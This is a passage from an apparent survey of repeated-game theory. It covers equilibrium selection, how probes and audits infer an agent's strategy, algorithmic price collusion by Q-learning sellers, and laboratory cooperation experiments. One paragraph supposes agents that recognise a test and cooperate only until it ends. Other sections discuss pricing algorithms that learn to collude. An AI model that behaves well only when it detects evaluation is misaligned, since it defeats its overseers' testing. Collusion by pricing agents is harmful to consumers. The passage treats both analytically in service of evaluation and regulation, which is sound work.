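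Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, criticise earlier models because features that seem to give one side bargaining power do not change the set of equilibrium payoffs. The prediction therefore still depends on which equilibrium the theorist picks. In their approach, the players select the equilibrium by negotiating.

### Evolution and mistakes

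Biologists and economists have also asked which strategies survive in a population where successful strategies spread. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains his joint work with Drew Fudenberg using the payoffs of the running example. If everyone always defects, a few players who use grim trigger can spread, because their long-run average payoff against defectors is no lower than a defector's, and they get 2 per round against each other.

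However, other inefficient strategies are harder to displace. Suppose everyone cooperates in one round and defects in the next, for an average payoff of 1, and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Newcomers who break it average 0, and those who follow it do no better than anyone else.

Occasional mistakes change this, because sooner or later somebody breaks the pattern by accident and the alternators then defect forever. Newcomers could follow the same pattern but cooperate once after it breaks, as a signal, and go on cooperating if the other player does too. The signal doesn't lower their long-run average payoff against alternators, and when they play each other they recover from mistakes and get nearly 2 per round, so they spread.

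Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general version of this in 1990. Bernergård (2010), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, summarises its assumptions that players do not discount future payoffs, their strategies have limited complexity, and mistakes are extremely rare. Under these assumptions, harsh punishments are vulnerable because mistakes trigger them, so strategies with milder punishments do better. But mild punishments cannot stop players from moving to more efficient play, so inefficient arrangements are vulnerable too.

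The theorem shows that a stable strategy gives each player at least their lowest payoff among the outcomes with the largest total payoff. In the running example, only (2, 2) has the largest total, so stable play must be fully cooperative. One stable strategy is to cooperate if both players did the same thing in the last round and to defect otherwise. After a mistake, both defect for one round and then resume cooperating.

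The theorem is weaker in games where the largest total can be split unequally. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers the ballet and the other boxing. An evening together gives 2 to the one who gets their preference and 1 to the other, so the limit is 1, although they could average 1.5 each by taking turns. Maskin gives another game in which the players settle on (2, 2) although other outcomes give (1, 4) and (4, 1). If one player deviates, both move permanently to whichever of these outcomes gives the deviator 1. This punishment has the largest possible total, so newcomers cannot gain by replacing it with something more efficient.

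The conclusion also depends on how the theory treats simplicity. In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1991) model players as simple machines and find that only outcomes with the largest total payoff survive. They use a modified definition of stability, which Volij (2001) rejects in *In defense of DEFECT*. Under the standard definition, Volij finds that the machine that always defects is the only stable one when simplicity matters only as a tie-breaker.

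Any machine more complex than the one that always defects is unstable because it has a twin of the same size that plays identically in its population but ignores what its opponent does. The twin can enter the population, and the always-defect machine does at least as well against the twin while being simpler. Binmore and Samuelson avoid this result by comparing average payoffs across the whole mixed population before considering simplicity. Volij objects that a machine can then count as stable even though a player would do better by switching to a simpler one. He also reports a 1996 result by David Cooper that a small positive cost of complexity, combined with a weaker notion of stability, allows any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

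### The risk of trusting a partner

Even when both players would like to cooperate, each may doubt that the other will. Suppose a player in the running example thinks that the partner uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If the player also considers only these two strategies, grim trigger is the better choice when

p ≥ (1 - δ) / (2δ)

Cooperation is already an equilibrium at δ = 1/3, but at δ = 0.4 a player must be at least 75% sure that the partner will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, being 5.6% sure is enough. If the player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, δ must be at least 1/2.

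*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derives a threshold from axioms that is always higher than the standard one and that predicted behaviour well in the paper's experiment. The calculation above shows one reason to expect a higher threshold. The standard formula leaves out the lone cooperator's payoff, which matters to a player who may be the only one to cooperate. If this payoff were -3 instead of -1, the equal-odds threshold would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, while the standard threshold would stay at 1/3.

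Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, links the threshold of Blonski and colleagues to an equilibrium he calls semi-grim, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise otherwise. In the running example, this equilibrium exists only if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, each player cooperates with probability of about 5% after a round in which only one defected. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies.

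These criteria mainly address whether players will cooperate at all, but the same reasoning counts against unequal arrangements. For example, the coin-toss arrangement gives player 1 an average of 2.5 and player 2 an average of 0.5. At δ = 0.9, player 2 should accept it only if at least 34% sure that player 1 will keep to it rather than always defect. Player 2 would also find it hard to tell whether player 1 is always defecting, because the arrangement allows player 1 to defect half the time.

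### Learning a stranger's convention

An agent could also let its partners choose the equilibrium and try to learn which one they chose. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies an outsider who joins a population whose members already cooperate well with each other. Any two members do about as well as in some stage-game equilibrium that no other stage-game equilibrium improves on for both players. Each member also uses a no-regret learning method, like the learner in the pricing game.

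These assumptions do not guarantee that the outsider can cooperate without preparation. The members might begin with a handshake, a sequence of moves that players use to show each other what they want. A partner who sees the wrong moves stops cooperating and switches to a cautious learning rule. With two actions per player and a ten-round handshake, there are about a million possible opening histories. An outsider who has seen half of them fails the handshake about half the time.

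The outsider can learn the convention by watching members play each other. Learning to copy a member for the whole game could take an enormous number of observations, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues instead have the outsider copy a member only until the two players' average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. The outsider then commits to a fixed lottery over actions, chosen so that the partner's best response earns about as much as before. The number of observations needed still grows exponentially, but with the length of the copying phase rather than the whole game.

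The second phase works only because the partner keeps adapting. If members do not have to respond sensibly to outsiders, a single wrong move by an outsider could set off a grim trigger, so the outsider has to copy a member perfectly.

The method applies most naturally to games such as Bach or Stravinsky, where the efficient outcomes are already equilibria of a single round. In the running example, mutual defection is the only single-round equilibrium, and a population could meet both assumptions by always defecting. The outsider could not sustain cooperation with a fixed lottery either, since no-regret learners defect against every fixed lottery.

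## Judging cooperative intent from play

An outsider who wants to join a convention has to infer it from the members' moves. Anyone deciding whether to trust a player must also judge from the player's moves, even though cooperativeness depends largely on what the player would do in situations that never arose.

### Any finite record fits some equilibrium

The usual folk theorems describe average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody ever observes. Rasmusen asked what an observer could see over a limited number of rounds, and proved that if players are patient enough, any finite sequence of actions can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

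The result requires only that the game has full dimensionality, the condition in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem, or that the repeated game has an equilibrium that each player prefers to some other equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions.

The proof takes whatever sequence the observer saw and builds strategies around it:

1. Everyone plays their part in the sequence until it ends.
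2. If nobody departed from it, they go on to an equilibrium that is good for all of them.
3. If somebody departs, they switch immediately and permanently to an equilibrium that is worse for that player.

A player who departs from the sequence can gain only while it lasts, but loses in every round afterward. If the player is patient enough, the loss outweighs the gain. The later play is credible because it is itself an equilibrium.

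In the running example, the good equilibrium can be mutual cooperation backed by grim trigger, and the bad one permanent mutual defection. The hardest sequence to sustain is one in which the same player cooperates in every round while the other defects. If it lasts T rounds, the exploited player gets an average of 3δᵀ - 1 by going along with it and 0 by refusing. Every sequence of T rounds is therefore possible if

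3δᵀ ≥ 1

At δ = 0.9, every possible record of up to ten rounds can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and more than a million ten-round records are possible. For example, one player might put up with ten exploitative rounds because cooperation is due to start in the eleventh and a refusal would cancel it. For the same to be true of every 100-round record, δ must be at least 0.989.

The exploited player gets less than the minmax payoff in each of those rounds. Rasmusen points out that this possibility is easy to miss in the standard theorems, because they restrict only the average payoff over the whole game. He concludes that some models have no observable implications, and that a theorist who favours one equilibrium has to argue for it on other grounds.

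### What an observer can still learn

Rasmusen's theorem shows that each record fits at least one equilibrium, but the equilibria need not be equally likely. For example, few people would expect a stranger to accept ten rounds of exploitation in the hope that the eleventh will be better. An observer who has some idea of which strategies are common can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each strategy is given the record, by multiplying the strategy's prior probability by the probability of the record under that strategy and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

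The theorem also depends on the players' patience. Suppose δ is 0.4 and neither player randomises. A player who cooperates through two defections in a row loses 0.84 in average payoff. The best future that any equilibrium could offer, 8/3 in every later round, adds only 0.43. An observer who knows δ can therefore rule out equilibrium play after two such rounds.

Steady cooperation can come from goodwill or from fear of punishment. A player who values the partner's payoff at least a third as much as their own cooperates whatever the partner does. A selfish player who faces grim trigger at δ = 0.9 also cooperates in every round, so the two players' records are identical as long as nobody defects.

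Suppose player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and both cooperate from then on. Player 1 may have exploited a partner who never retaliates, justly punished player 2 for an earlier defection, or defected by mistake. The two may also have agreed to take turns defecting. The previous round often settles which explanation is right, but an observer who started watching late won't have seen it. Under private monitoring, even a full record of the moves may not be enough, because player 1 may have been punishing a defection that only player 1 thought had happened.

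### Two probes

A tester can learn more by deviating on purpose, as experimenters have done with both people and AI agents. Suppose the tester and the agent cooperate for ten rounds, and the tester then defects in round 11 before cooperating again. The table shows the agent's next moves if it makes no mistakes.

| Agent's strategy | Round 12 | Round 13 | Round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
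| Grim trigger | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Repayment | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate only if both did the same thing last round | Defect | Defect | Defect |

The strategy in the bottom row is the stable one from Fudenberg and Maskin's evolutionary model, and here it looks exactly like grim trigger. It resumes cooperation only after a round in which both players defect. The tester can tell the two apart by defecting once more during the punishment, because this agent then cooperates in the next round, whereas a grim trigger agent never cooperates again.

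Tit-for-tat and repayment are harder to tell apart. Under repayment, an agent that has done nothing wrong defects after the tester's offence and keeps defecting until the tester cooperates once. Tit-for-tat produces the same behaviour by copying the tester's last move. The two strategies differ only in how the agent behaves after its own offence, so no series of moves by the tester can separate them as long as the agent makes no mistakes.

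So the tester has to make the agent defect when its strategy calls for cooperation. The tester could change the agent's move to a defection in round 14, then retaliate by defecting once in round 15. Under both strategies the agent cooperates in round 15. In round 16, a tit-for-tat agent copies the retaliation and defects, while a repayment agent accepts the retaliation for its error and cooperates.

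The agent must be able to see that it defected in round 14. Otherwise the retaliation looks unprovoked, and the agent defects in round 16 under either strategy. The tester must also retaliate, because if it overlooks the error, both kinds of agent keep cooperating.

### Updating on the results

Suppose the observer starts with the beliefs in the first column below and thinks the agent makes the opposite of its intended move 2% of the time. The agent cooperates for ten rounds. It answers the first probe by defecting in round 12 and cooperating in round 13. After the induced error, it cooperates in rounds 15 and 16.

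| Strategy | Before play | After ten cooperative rounds | After the first probe | After the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 30% | 33% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Grim trigger | 20% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 30% | 33% | 73% | 5.5% |
| Repayment | 10% | 11% | 24% | 89% |

Ten rounds of cooperation rule out an agent that always defects but don't distinguish between the other types. The first probe makes repayment more likely, but tit-for-tat is still three times as likely as repayment. After the second probe, repayment is about 16 times as likely as tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat agent would cooperate in round 16 only by accident.

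Mistakes in ordinary play provide the same kind of evidence. If each player makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, 100 rounds contain about four mistakes on average, and the responses to them may distinguish the strategies without a probe.

The calculation can mislead if the list of strategies is incomplete. An agent that follows the repayment strategy for 20 rounds and then defects forever would produce the same record, but an observer who has not thought of that strategy cannot assign it any probability.

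Probing a real partner also lowers the tester's expected payoff. At δ = 0.9, a tester who probes a grim trigger agent and then tries to restore cooperation averages 0.13 instead of 2. Given the beliefs after ten rounds, and ignoring accidents, the tester expects about 1.54 from probing, and only 1.81 even if it would go on to exploit an agent that never retaliates. If the agent is a computer program, the tester can avoid the loss by probing a copy.

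### Removing the reason to be afraid

These probes show how an agent responds to a defection, and hence what threat it poses, but not why it cooperates. A selfish player and an altruist may both retaliate once and then forgive. To find out whether an agent cooperates out of fear of retaliation, the tester can change the game so that defection cannot be punished and see whether the agent still cooperates.

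One way is to lower δ, for instance by announcing a high chance that play will end after each round. Suppose the agent gives the partner's payoff a weight of a, and the partner uses grim trigger. The agent then has reason to cooperate if

δ ≥ (1 - 3a) / (3 - a)

A selfish agent cooperates only if δ is at least 1/3. An agent that still cooperates at δ = 0.2 must put a weight of at least 1/7 on the other player's payoff. In a round that both players know is the last, δ is effectively 0, so the weight must be at least 1/3. The lowest δ at which an agent cooperates is therefore a rough measure of its goodwill.

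Raising the payoff for defecting alone is a less clear test of cooperative intent. Once that payoff exceeds 5, a lone defection gives the two players a larger combined payoff than mutual cooperation, so even an agent that cares equally about both players would want to take turns defecting.

Changing δ has its own problems. The agent has to believe what the tester says about when play will end. A player who follows tit-for-tat out of habit does not count rounds, and so cooperates in the last one without any goodwill. Someone who expects others to hear about the game may cooperate for the sake of their reputation. Conversely, a player with some goodwill but a weight below 1/3 defects in the last round, as a selfish player does.

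An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose 10% of agents would exploit a real partner, and half of these recognise the test and cooperate until it is over. If an agent passes, the chance that it is an exploiter falls from 10% to 5.3%. More tests of the same kind don't lower it further, because the remaining exploiters pass every time. Only a test that they fail to recognise can do so.

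### Asking for the whole strategy

If the agent is a program, the tester can check what it would do in every possible situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) apply this idea to pricing software in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. An auditor takes a copy of each seller's policy that no longer learns and records the price it would choose after every possible pair of prices in the previous period. The auditor then draws an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow, which shows where play would go from any starting point.

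The first market studied has two sellers and three prices, and all 101 of its Nash equilibria are known. In typical collusive equilibria, nearly every route back to the high price first passes through a punishment state of low prices. In a plainly competitive equilibrium, every state leads directly to the low price, and play stays there.

Across 1,800 trained pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices each, the size of the largest bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with an index of how far profits exceeded the competitive level. An auditor can measure the bottleneck without knowing the sellers' costs or the demand for the product.

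However, the method misses grim trigger. If a deviation leads to permanently low prices, most of the map looks competitive, and the high price occupies a small, separate region. Of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive, 27 contain a collusive price sustained by this threat. Learned policies rarely took this form.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the sellers' memory. Two sellers with 15 possible prices need 225 answers if they remember one period and more than 11 million if they remember three. An auditor who samples the states may miss the ones that matter, and a policy that keeps learning after the audit may change. The auditor also has to verify that the sellers use the policy they submitted. Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that a bottleneck does not establish agreement, intent or harm, since it may reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary response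 in a state the algorithm rarely met in training.

In the running example, an auditor could not reliably distinguish tit-for-tat from repayment by asking an agent what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. If its partner has just defected alone, a repayment agent would retaliate if the defection was an offence but cooperate if the partner was collecting a debt. So the auditor has to ask about at least two rounds of history, which makes 16 questions.

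### Retaliation without a threat

Probes have been most influential in the study of pricing algorithms, where one widely cited result shows how easily a tester can misread them. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning sellers, which settled on high prices. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both prices later returned to their old level. The researchers took this as evidence that the sellers had learned a scheme of reward and punishment.

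Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in almost the same way and found the same pattern. In 98% of pairs, prices returned to where they had been. With learning switched off, they then added several controls:

- They forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. The rival's price dropped and recovered in much the same way.
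- They mapped all 225 states. In 89% of pairs, every state led to the same final cycle of prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.
- They matched the agents with a seller programmed to use grim trigger from a cooperative start. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it, and these agents never cooperated again.
- They paired agents from separate training runs. The collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13.
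- They calculated the best reply to each trained seller. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original experiment, but the best plan for deviating raised profit by 17.5% on average.

The first control is weaker than it looks, because players using Abreu's simple strategies punish departures from the plan in either direction, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger rule may do the same. The best-reply calculation is more damaging, because a punishment that leaves a profitable deviation available does not deter a seller able to find it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped experimenting and never tried the profitable deviations. Their main experiment stopped training after a fixed time, but when they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average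 gain from the best deviation was still 10.4%.

Probing an agent in the prisoner's dilemma requires similar controls. An agent that defects for a round after anything unusual would look like a tit-for-tat player if the tester only tried defecting. An agent may also cooperate only with the partner it trained with.

### What makes an agent cooperative

Even an observer who knew an agent's whole strategy would need a standard for judging whether it is cooperative. The table compares five strategies at δ = 0.9.

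| Agent | Payoffs when a selfish partner responds as well as possible (agent, partner) | Equilibrium with a copy of itself | Partner's continuation payoff after one mistaken defection | Altruistic regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | -1, 3 | None | 2 | -3 |
| Grim trigger | 2, 2 | Efficient, subgame-perfect | 0 | -2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2 | Efficient, Nash only | 1.7 | -2 |
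| Repayment | 2, 2 | Efficient, subgame-perfect | 1.7 | -2 |
| Always defect | 0, 0 | Inefficient, subgame-perfect | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to judge cooperative intent is by the outcome, but the outcome depends on the partner as well as the agent, since no agent can reach mutual cooperation with a partner who always defects. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) addresses this by measuring how well an agent achieves mutual gains across many partners and environments. It uses only settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain that arise.

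Another standard is whether the agent's strategy belongs to an efficient equilibrium. Always cooperating fails, because a copy of the agent would do better by defecting against it. Grim trigger passes, and so does a strategy that enforces payoffs of (2.5, 0.5) in the agent's favour. The two agents in the previous section who each enforced their own turn-taking plan would both pass, although they got 0.2 each.

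A third standard is how an agent responds to deviation. Grim trigger does badly by this standard because one slip by the partner ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat and repayment are equally forgiving of a partner's error and differ only after the agent's own error. An agent that always cooperates is the most forgiving, but it is also easy to exploit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates cooperativeness from unilateral charity. It rates cooperativeness from -3 to +3 by how strong an incentive is needed to override the tendency, and treats both extremes as faults.

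Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, judge the agent by what its partner gets. They have in mind assistants that work with the same people for a long time, and who may be abandoned if they behave badly. Among the stage-game equilibria that no other improves on for both players, their measure takes the one that is worst for the partner. The agent's altruistic regret is the sum, over all rounds, of

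partner's payoff in that equilibrium - partner's actual payoff

The lower an agent's altruistic regret, the better it has treated its partner. The measure works well when the efficient outcomes are already stage-game equilibria. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, the two ways of matching give payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). If the players insist on different ones, both get 0, and their altruistic regrets are 1 and 2 per round. An agent that insists on its favourite has no altruistic regret if its partner gives in.

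In the running example, the benchmark is mutual defection, so even an agent that always defects meets it. Using equilibria of the repeated game instead would hardly help, because the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner gives it just above 0. The benchmark would have to come from a fairness norm, such as 2 for each player. Çelikok and colleagues expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but always cooperating with a selfish partner is an exception.

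### Regret or conduct

Competition authorities face the same question, but they look for cooperation between sellers in order to stop it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) sets out two definitions of collusion. Under Joseph Harrington's definition, firms collude when their strategies reward each other for keeping prices high and punish departures. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategies or learning methods produce them. American law has generally required evidence that the firms communicated.

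A definition based on conduct would miss the sellers described by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who sustain high prices without any programmed threats. A test based only on price levels could miss other cases. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that competitors can coordinate so that each one's prices, taken separately, have the same distribution as under competition, in which case the test would flag them no more often than it flags honest firms.

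In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing each seller's swap regret, the amount it could have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. The auditor estimates this from the seller's own data. A seller with low regret is responding almost as well as it can to the market, as competitive sellers do. Any seller can choose to do this, whatever its rivals do.

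The auditor can learn what other prices would have earned only if the seller experiments with them. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, bounds the number of rounds needed to distinguish sellers with regret below some level from those with more than twice that level. The bound quadruples if the level is halved, and grows 100-fold if the seller tries its rarest price a tenth as often.

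The original audit required sellers to try every price now and then. An honest shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data. They also show that ordinary regret, measured against the best single price, is too weak a test, because one seller can manipulate another into high prices while both have low ordinary regret.

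Their main worry is that an auditor seldom knows a seller's costs exactly, and a high price looks competitive if those costs are high. In their simulations, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed the audit when the auditor's estimated cost range was narrow and passed when it was wide. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry.

The audit evaluates a particular run of the algorithm, regardless of why the prices came about. Hartline notes that inspecting a Q-learning seller's code would not reveal intent to collude, even if the seller had learned to. The audit also does not have to distinguish a manipulative seller from a naive one, because neither is competitive and it can fail both. Regulators could instead run algorithms through a standard set of test cases, which would show more about conduct, but a published test is the easiest kind to recognise.

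In the running example, every player who cooperates would fail the audit. A cooperator has a swap regret of 1 per round, whether it cooperates out of kindness or fear of a grim trigger. A player who always defects has no swap regret and passes.

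## How people punish and cooperate in experiments

Laboratory experimenters choose the payoffs and the chance that play continues, so they can run some tests that are impossible when observing ordinary play. After each round, a computer usually decides whether the same two people play another, with a known probability of continuing that serves as δ. When the game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts over. The experimenters pay players according to their scores.

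### When people cooperate

In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 studies. The 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, including some games that lasted a single round.

The running example uses rescaled payoffs from a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the pooled data how many people would cooperate in the first round with these payoffs.

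| Chance that play continues | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Newcomers behave similarly at all three continuation probabilities, but their behavior diverges with experience. At 10.5%, well below the critical value of 1/3, no threat can sustain cooperation, and most people learn to defect. Roth and Murnighan found a weaker effect, with cooperation rising only from 19% to 36%, but their participants played one game at each probability, against a programmed opponent.

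Across all the studies, when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 34% of participants cooperated at the start of their first game and 14% at the start of their seventh. When it could be an equilibrium, 51% and 49% did. So for experienced players to cooperate, it seems close to necessary that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but even then only about half of them cooperate.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo ran one treatment with the same payoffs as the running example, except that a lone cooperator got the equivalent of -7 instead of -1. At δ = 0.875, cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is at least a 35% chance that the partner uses grim trigger rather than always defecting. Yet only about a third of the 20 participants cooperated at the start of the seventh game.

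Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation is about as rare as in a one-round game unless a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect would earn more by cooperating. When that condition held, 63% of players cooperated at the start of the fifteenth game. Luck also played a part, because people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their partner in the previous game, usually a different person, had done so.

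The theory also predicts that players won't cooperate if they know which round is last. In a 2005 experiment, Dal Bó found less cooperation in games with a known end than in games of the same average length with a random end. But people still cooperate in the early rounds of games with a known end, and cooperation falls close to zero only in the last round.

Most of this cooperation seems to be calculated. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let participants choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. People cooperated more when the round was not the last, and few cooperated in the last round even when they knew the other player was cooperating. In other studies, generosity in a separate task, where one person divides money with another, predicted cooperation only when no threat could sustain it as an equilibrium.

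However, the chance of continuing may not be a perfect stand-in for patience. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount factor δ, some of which combine a longer game with payoffs that shrink from round to round. When people expected a longer interaction, more defected and fewer used grim trigger, although these games are equivalent in theory.

### Strategies that people write down

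Cooperation rates do not show what people would do after a defection. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had participants specify a strategy that was then played for them. Specifying a strategy had a negligible effect on their behaviour.

The table shows how many people chose each of the three main strategies. On the running example's scale, a lone defector got either 2.18, for a critical δ of about 0.08, or 7.14, for a critical δ of 0.72.

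| Lone defector's payoff | δ | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 36% |
| 2.18 | 0.75 | 12% | 30% | 35% |
| 7.14 | 0.5 | 53% | 5% | 6% |
| 7.14 | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 7.14 | 0.9 | 14% | 39% | 17% |
| 7.14 | 0.95 | 22% | 25% | 6% |

These three strategies made up more than half of the choices in every row. At most 8% of participants chose to cooperate unconditionally, so nearly everyone who planned to cooperate also planned to respond to defection.

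People do not seem to care much whether a threat is credible in the sense of subgame perfection. Tit-for-tat is usually not subgame-perfect, but it was more popular than grim trigger in the two treatments where future rounds mattered most. Few people used the strategy of cooperating only if both players did the same thing in the last round, although it is subgame-perfect for patient players and did well in Fudenberg and Maskin's evolutionary model.

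### Estimating strategies from choices

Most experiments record only moves, so researchers have to infer the strategies from them. In the most common method, they list the strategies people might use and assume that each participant sticks to one of them but sometimes makes a mistake. They then find the mix of strategies and the rate of mistakes that make the recorded moves most likely.

Suppose a partner defects in round 3 and cooperates afterwards, and a participant who has always cooperated defects in rounds 4, 5 and 6. Grim trigger explains the participant's moves without any mistakes. Tit-for-tat requires two mistakes, because it would have returned to cooperation in round 5, and unconditional cooperation requires three. If people make mistakes 5% of the time, these moves are 361 times as likely under grim trigger as under tit-for-tat. The three strategies predict the same moves until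 someone defects, so inferring which one a participant uses depends on games with a defection.

Dal Bó and Fréchette compared such estimates with the strategies their participants had written down and found a fairly good match. The method is less reliable if researchers leave a popular strategy off the list, because it then assigns that strategy's players to the closest listed strategy.

Breitmoser disputes the standard list of strategies. For one treatment with δ = 0.75, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber attributed 55% of play to tit-for-tat, but Breitmoser estimated from the same data that 90% of participants used semi-grim, which randomises after a round in which only one player defected. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player. One type nearly always defects, and the other two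 play semi-grim but differ in how often they cooperate in the opening round. On this reading, a defection changes the probability of cooperation but does not trigger a certain punishment.

Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies, none of which involves randomising, fit most games exactly. After each participant's first four games, these strategies account for 84% of the play in games of more than one round. This evidence is limited because the average game lasted about three rounds, and several strategies fit a short game of steady cooperation. But the five strategies still account for most of the play in longer games alone.

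Romero and Rosokha (2017) also find that people in longer games mainly play tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect. They add that some people respond to more than the last round, which makes cooperation decline within a game, and that the usual estimates may overlook this.

### Leniency when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people respond when a defection may be an accident. Each game continued after every round with probability δ = 7/8. In most treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8, and both players saw only the resulting moves. Two players who always intended to cooperate would see at least one defection in 23% of rounds. A pair using grim trigger would therefore stop cooperating after about four rounds on average, half the expected length of the game.

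According to the survey, people were more patient with each other when the game included errors. Lenient strategies, which wait for two or three defections before punishing, and forgiving ones, which return to cooperation after a punishment, rose from 47% of play without errors to 74% with them. Grim trigger fell from 12% to 5%. Unconditional cooperation also fell, from 24% to 2%, perhaps because some people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally in the error-free treatment had rarely faced a defection.

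This agrees with the theory in one respect, since players who punish every false alarm lose more than they need to. But people adopted these strategies even though grim trigger could also have sustained cooperation in these treatments.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, extended the comparison to private signals. They kept the game the same and varied only what players could see. People sustained cooperation whether the signals were clear, noisy and public, or noisy and private. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient under both kinds of noise. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) have since run this kind of experiment with correlated public signals, where the signal about one player also carries information about the other.

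Aoyagi and Frechette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, used a continuous public signal, much like the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. Payoffs fell as the noise increased. Players earned less than the best symmetric equilibrium allows when the signal was fairly clear, but more when it was very noisy. Symmetric equilibrium threats alone therefore cannot explain their cooperation in the noisiest games.

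### Paying to punish

In all these games, a player punishes by defecting, which gives the punisher a higher payoff in that round. Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak (2008) added a third action to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, letting a player give up some payoff to reduce the other's by a larger amount. People cooperated more with this option, but average payoffs did not rise, and the players who earned the most tended to use it least. In a control treatment without the option, where a lone defector got the equivalent of 4, an estimated 61% of participants used tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

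Two players can punish each other simply by withholding cooperation, but in a larger group this hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. Paying to punish individuals may therefore be more useful there. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested this in long games in which group members contribute to a common good. When everyone could see contributions clearly, more severe punishments led to higher contributions and higher payoffs, even after subtracting the cost of punishing.

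The benefit disappeared when people saw contributions imperfectly. An ordinary punishment option then left them with lower payoffs than having no punishment option, even in the long run. Payoffs recovered only when the available punishment was very severe. Dreber and colleagues' result may not hold for groups that can see who is to blame. Ambrus and Greiner give a reason to doubt that costly punishment helps when blame is unclear.

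### Agreeing on a plan under noise

Theories of renegotiation predict that people will call off punishments that hurt both sides, and that this will limit how much they can cooperate. Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring*, tested the predicted limit on cooperation. Two partners secretly chose how much effort to put into a project and saw only whether it succeeded. Before choosing, they could send each other structured, non-binding proposals, such as a joint effort level for the current round and what to do in the next round after a success or a failure.

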